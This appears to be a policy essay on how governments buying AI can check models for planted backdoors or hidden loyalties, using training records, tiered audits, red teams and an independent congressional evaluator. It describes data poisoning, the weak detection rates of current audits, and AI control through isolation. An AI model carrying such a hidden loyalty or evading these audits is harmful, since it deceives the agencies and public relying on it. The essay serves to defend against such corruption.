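The order doesn't mention training data or hidden loyalties. Its benchmark measures what a model can do, and a corrupted model could score the same as a clean one. Thirty days with an unreleased model would still give the government a valuable chance to look for backdoors, especially if it had the weights, but the order doesn't require developers to provide them.

The framework itself may go further. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had met their August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported allegations that the framework could be used to hide manipulation and corruption. The government handed over 132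 pages in September, but according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they revealed the framework only "very partly". By November, the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons don't obviously apply to basic facts such as whether the testers examine weights, whether they look for backdoors, and what happens when a model fails. Without these facts, another agency can't tell whether a model that has been through the process is less likely to be corrupted.

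The order is formally voluntary and expressly creates no licensing requirement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only. A Cato Institute policy analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware feared that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. A developer in that position may find it hard to challenge a test result that outsiders cannot see.

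CAISI has become less open too. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. The Associated Press later reported, in a story carried by HeadTopics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the office, now renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and that its staff had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Either way, the officials who choose which AI to buy and those who test it would increasingly answer to the same people.

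## What could a buyer require now, and who should check?

A government can ask suppliers for better evidence now, before a cheap and complete proof of training exists. It could ask for more evidence where corruption would do more harm, and require suppliers to start early on keeping records that cost little to keep but that nobody can recreate later. Someone who doesn't answer to the officials choosing the model would also need to check the evidence.

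### Three purchases

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit for AI companies, with loose estimates of their cost. A limited audit takes a few weeks or months, relies heavily on what the company says and costs around $300,000 to $600,000. A moderate audit takes months, includes samples of logs and training data, and costs $1 million or more. The two highest levels involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Only these two levels are meant to catch a company that is deliberately deceiving its auditors.

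The sketch below combines these levels with the methods for checking training. It is the author's own, and no government has adopted it.

| Purchase | Evidence to require | Feasible in late 2026? | Extra cost to the supplier | Who could still corrupt the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Signed list of base model, datasets and teacher models; fingerprint of the weights; stored training records; limited audit | Yes | $300,000–600,000 per audit, plus storage | The company's leaders, a careful employee, or anyone who poisons web pages |
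| Coding agent on government systems | All of the above; moderate audit with access to weights and post-training data; replayable or attested fine-tuning | Partly | $1 million or more per audit, plus roughly 10–50% on the recorded training | Anyone whose poison got in before the recorded stage, or looks innocent in the declared data |
| Model for intelligence or military use | All of the above; attested records from the first step of pre-training, in a data centre the developer doesn't run; continuous audit by cleared staff | Not for existing frontier models | Several million dollars a year for audits, plus 10% or more of training costs | Someone who defeats the hardware or hides poison in innocent-looking data, or an official who picks a compliant auditor |

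For the office assistant, software can produce the signed list automatically. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a developer submits a model, a dataset and settings to a training platform. The platform records their hashes, trains the model and returns it with the signed list, called a bill of materials. An engineer can't edit the list afterwards without being detected, but whoever runs the platform could.

The stored records are probably the best value in the table. Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving a snapshot at every training step would create major storage bottlenecks, but a buyer could ask for far fewer. At 12 bytes per weight, 81 checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights, including optimizer states, would take up about a petabyte. Storing that much costs roughly $240,000 a year at ordinary cloud prices. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) draws on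 accounting to argue that oversight begins too late if nobody kept records at the time.

An AI office assistant can do harm by slightly favouring someone in thousands of memos. A limited audit can test for this by giving the model pairs of similar proposals and swapping the names attached to them. If the model picks a favoured contractor 55% of the time instead of 50%, about 800 comparisons would usually reveal the preference. The comparisons wouldn't show whether anyone had planted it, and the auditor would have to guess whom the model might favour.

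A coding agent needs closer checking because one planted flaw could open a whole system to attack. Auditors have replayed fine-tuning exactly for models with up to 14 billion weights. For larger models, the developer could use protected hardware, though published speed tests used only one server. A 13% slowdown would add $650,000 to fine-tuning that costs $5 million in computing. For reinforcement learning, the buyer would have to settle for signed logs of the answers and scores, plus a fingerprint of the reward model.

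The auditor should also search the post-training data for planted examples. This worked for Lamerton and Roger, but the poisoned examples in their tests made up at least 3% of the data. A real attacker might use a much smaller share. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to test whether the developer's filters catch them.

Since none of this provides much evidence about pre-training, the agency should assume the agent may be corrupted. The agency could run the agent in an isolated environment, limit it to narrow tasks and log everything it does. Banerjee and Aarne call this AI control, and it may be the most useful protection a buyer can get immediately.

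The military package isn't available for existing frontier models because no developer is known to have recorded pre-training in this way. The government would have to set its requirements before training starts, since Liu and Sharma's verifier, for example, rejects a record unless it contains the fingerprint of training code declared beforehand. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level of audit might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

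Cost could be a bigger obstacle than technology. If pre-training costs $1 billion and protected hardware slows it by 10–13%, the developer loses $100–130 million. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies had a ceiling of $200 million each. A developer is unlikely to spend half or more of that on evidence for one customer. The government would have to pay for the evidence, accept cheaper random checks, or ask for full records only of post-training. Until the government has better evidence, it should avoid giving any one model the power to act alone in these settings.

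### Checking the government's own officials

The evidence is of little use if the person checking it wants the model to be corrupt. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that American oversight has a serious gap here. The government bodies able to test frontier models, such as the Commerce Department's AI testing office and the NSA, are all in the executive branch. They have good reason to check a model for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to check for loyalty to the president or their own leaders.

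The executive branch also has great power over developers. It awards contracts, decides which products agencies may buy, grants export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. A developer might guess what its evaluator would like and adjust the model to suit, without being asked.

The think tank's precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide that question. The case shows that officials pressure technology companies. It is weaker evidence that they would ask for a hidden loyalty, since the person who wrote a post can see that it was removed. But the argument doesn't depend on such a request, because an evaluator's conflict of interest is a problem even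 if today's officials are honest.

The proposed remedy is for Congress to create its own evaluator, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models used in government and their commercial versions, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. In a newsletter version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995.

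#### Would Congress do it well?

Congress has few people who could do this work. FedScoop reported that its research service tested six models on about 1,000 bills, found that most fell short of its standards, and then sought money for five data scientists and AI developers. FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* reports that GAO plans to hire AI specialists faster but that its IT unit has lost many staff.

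Executive agencies also struggle to find experts who can judge vendors' proposals and the performance of AI systems, according to Collins (2026) in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*. A small specialist team is affordable. Twenty people at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $8 million a year, less than the budget of the Commerce Department's testing office. GAO could also draw on its existing network of outside experts in government, universities and industry (GAO, 2026).

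Checking models used for classified work is harder. GAO already examines military AI, and its *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Pentagon, covers guidance, staffing and responsibilities. Testing a model's weights for hidden loyalties would be a new kind of work. If the military uses a standard commercial model, the evaluator could test the weights outside the classified network and publish their fingerprint for the military to compare with its own copy. If the model has been fine-tuned on classified data, cleared staff would have to test that version inside the network, and Congress would need to guarantee their access by law so that the agency under examination couldn't refuse.

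An evaluator in Congress could become another source of pressure. The Foundation for American Innovation itself calls evaluation "dual-use", because access that lets the government check a model also gives it a chance to shape the model. A committee chair could hint that a good report depends on how the model talks about the chair's party. An evaluator with no say over contracts or chip licences would pose less danger than an executive agency. Congress could reduce the danger further by requiring the evaluator to publish its test criteria and record every request from a politician.

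Partisan capture is the objection the proposal addresses least well. The president nominates GAO's head, subject to Senate confirmation, and in October 2026 the office had only an acting head. When one party controls Congress and the presidency, its legislators may not want to embarrass the president. Forethought recommends that developers share safety information with legislators from all major parties. Congress could go further and let the minority party's leaders order a test and see the full results. With that protection, a second evaluator seems well worth having alongside the executive agencies that know more about foreign spies.

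### Red teams, standards and private auditors

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four other measures:

- **Red teams**, which are groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' networks, while private security firms tried to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for frontier developers with large federal contracts.
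- **Voluntary security standards from NIST**, at three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about 10 professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against states that can put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into one operation.
- **A centre for sharing information** about attacks, run by the Department of Homeland Security, with legal protection for companies that report data poisoning to one another.
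- **Three research programmes**, on detecting corrupted models, securing AI infrastructure and safely using models that nobody fully trusts.

The red teams would be especially useful because they would show whether a developer's defences work against people trying to beat them. A 1997 exercise of this kind exposed weaknesses in US military networks and led to what eventually became US Cyber Command. But executive agencies would run most of these measures, so the measures would protect better against foreign spies and rogue employees than against a senior official.

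Private auditors could make the checks somewhat more independent if they get enough access. Forethought wants them to see the model's internals, the training data, the code used to train the model and generate data, and the history of changes to that code. Planting a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques, which would be much easier to spot in the code than in the finished model.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), verifiers could see unredacted records at any time, and developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the market for verifiers to attract former AI company engineers and other experts whom the government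 would struggle to hire.

The bill would need changes to deal with secret loyalties. It requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but doesn't apply the same test to their relationship with the executive branch. An official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would grant and revoke their licences. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity. Its list of reportable incidents covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights, which might not include a change the chief executive had approved.

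Letting suppliers choose their own auditors is another weak point. Brundage and colleagues warn that this has caused repeated problems in other industries. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. A government buyer could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and charging the supplier a fixed fee, but then it would be choosing who checks its own officials. For military models, Congress's evaluator could choose the auditor instead.

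Many of the auditor's tools are AI models, so they could be corrupted too. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, built their auditing agent on a Claude model. If someone had corrupted several Claude models in the same way, that agent might overlook the loyalty it was looking for. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend getting evaluation tools from a different source than the models being tested. They cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for dangerous content.

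### When does a second supplier help?

Forethought recommends that governments use AI from several independent developers to build military systems. With only one supplier, a single secret loyalty could affect every system the military has. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees use models from different companies to check each other's work.

The benefit of having two suppliers depends on how the government uses their models. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of having its model corrupted for the same person's benefit, and the two risks are independent. If the army uses one model and the navy uses the other, the chance that at least one service has a corrupted model rises to about 4%, although the damage is less likely to reach both services. If each model instead has to approve the other's work, the chance that both are corrupted is only 0.04%. An uncorrupted model could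 still miss a subtle security hole, so the protection would be weaker than this number implies.

Now add a 1% chance that some shared cause corrupts both models. The chance that both are corrupted rises from 0.04% to about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. Before counting two suppliers as independent, a buyer should look for several possible causes:

- **The same web pages.** Both developers may collect the same poisoned documents, though different filters might remove them from one dataset.
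- **The same base model.** Two companies may have fine-tuned the same open-weight model, along with any backdoor in it. The test by Zhu and colleagues could reveal this if the buyer has both sets of weights.
- **The same teacher.** One developer may have trained on another model's answers, which can sometimes pass on hidden traits even when the two models have different bases.
- **The same data vendor.** A company that sells post-training examples to several developers could poison all of them.
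- **The same powerful official.** An official with influence over every developer's contracts or chips could ask them all for the same favour.

A buyer could investigate most of these culprits by asking for the signed list of base models, teachers and data sources in the first row of the sketch. The list won't show whether an official pressured the supplier. A supplier in another country might resist that pressure better, but it would be subject to its own government's influence. An evaluator outside the executive branch probably offers more protection against such pressure than a third or fourth American supplier.

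### What developers stand to lose and gain

A developer's training data and methods are among its most valuable secrets, and more checking exposes them to more people. The industry group NetChoice said the auditing and data-sharing rules in a bipartisan AI bill could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Privacy law may limit who can see some of the data, and export controls may exclude auditors who are foreign nationals. An auditor who works for several competing companies may also carry ideas between them.

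Companies considering a merger already put confidential files in a "clean room", an isolated environment where an approved team can study them but not take copies away. An AI auditor could likewise search the training data at the developer's premises and leave with only the findings. Keeping the model's weights on site also avoids creating another copy for spies to steal. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested protected hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but so far only on small systems that customers don't use.

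Security is also a reason for some secrecy. Auditors need to see a developer's data filters, but the public probably shouldn't, because attackers could use the details to get poisoned data past the filters.

Audit costs would weigh more heavily on small contracts. A $1 million audit is only 0.5% of a $200 million contract, but a $300,000 audit would take 60% of the revenue from a $500,000 contract. The FRONTIER Act would require private verifiers only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the sponsors, says such thresholds would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

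Size thresholds make sense for dangers that come from a model's abilities, but they work less well for hidden loyalties, because a small contractor could plant one while fine-tuning an open-weight model for an intelligence agency. The requirement should therefore depend on what the model will be used for, and agencies should share the cost. One audit of a base model could serve every agency that uses it, and each contractor would have to document only its own changes. If 50 agencies split a $1 million audit, each would pay $20,000. The government could also fund shared audits of popular open-weight models, since their developers may have no contract with it.

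Agencies aren't yet good at sharing this kind of information. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* describes a GAO review of 44 AI contracts and agreements, which found that agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, including lessons about testing requirements.

Developers could also benefit from being checked. If an official asked a developer to build a secret loyalty into a model, the developer could refuse on the grounds that its independent evaluators would find it. Dillingham and colleagues think this would make officials less likely to ask. It would also help an honest chief executive who feared losing government contracts.

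With today's tests, though, the developer would be bluffing. Even if three evaluators each matched the 22% success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues' agent on the hardest models, and their results were independent, all three would miss the loyalty almost half the time. The refusal would be much more convincing if the developer had attested records of every training step and had committed to a dataset that Congress's evaluator could search. Complying would then leave evidence that the developer couldn't safely remove. The official could still make the demand openly, but legislators and courts would have a chance to stop it.
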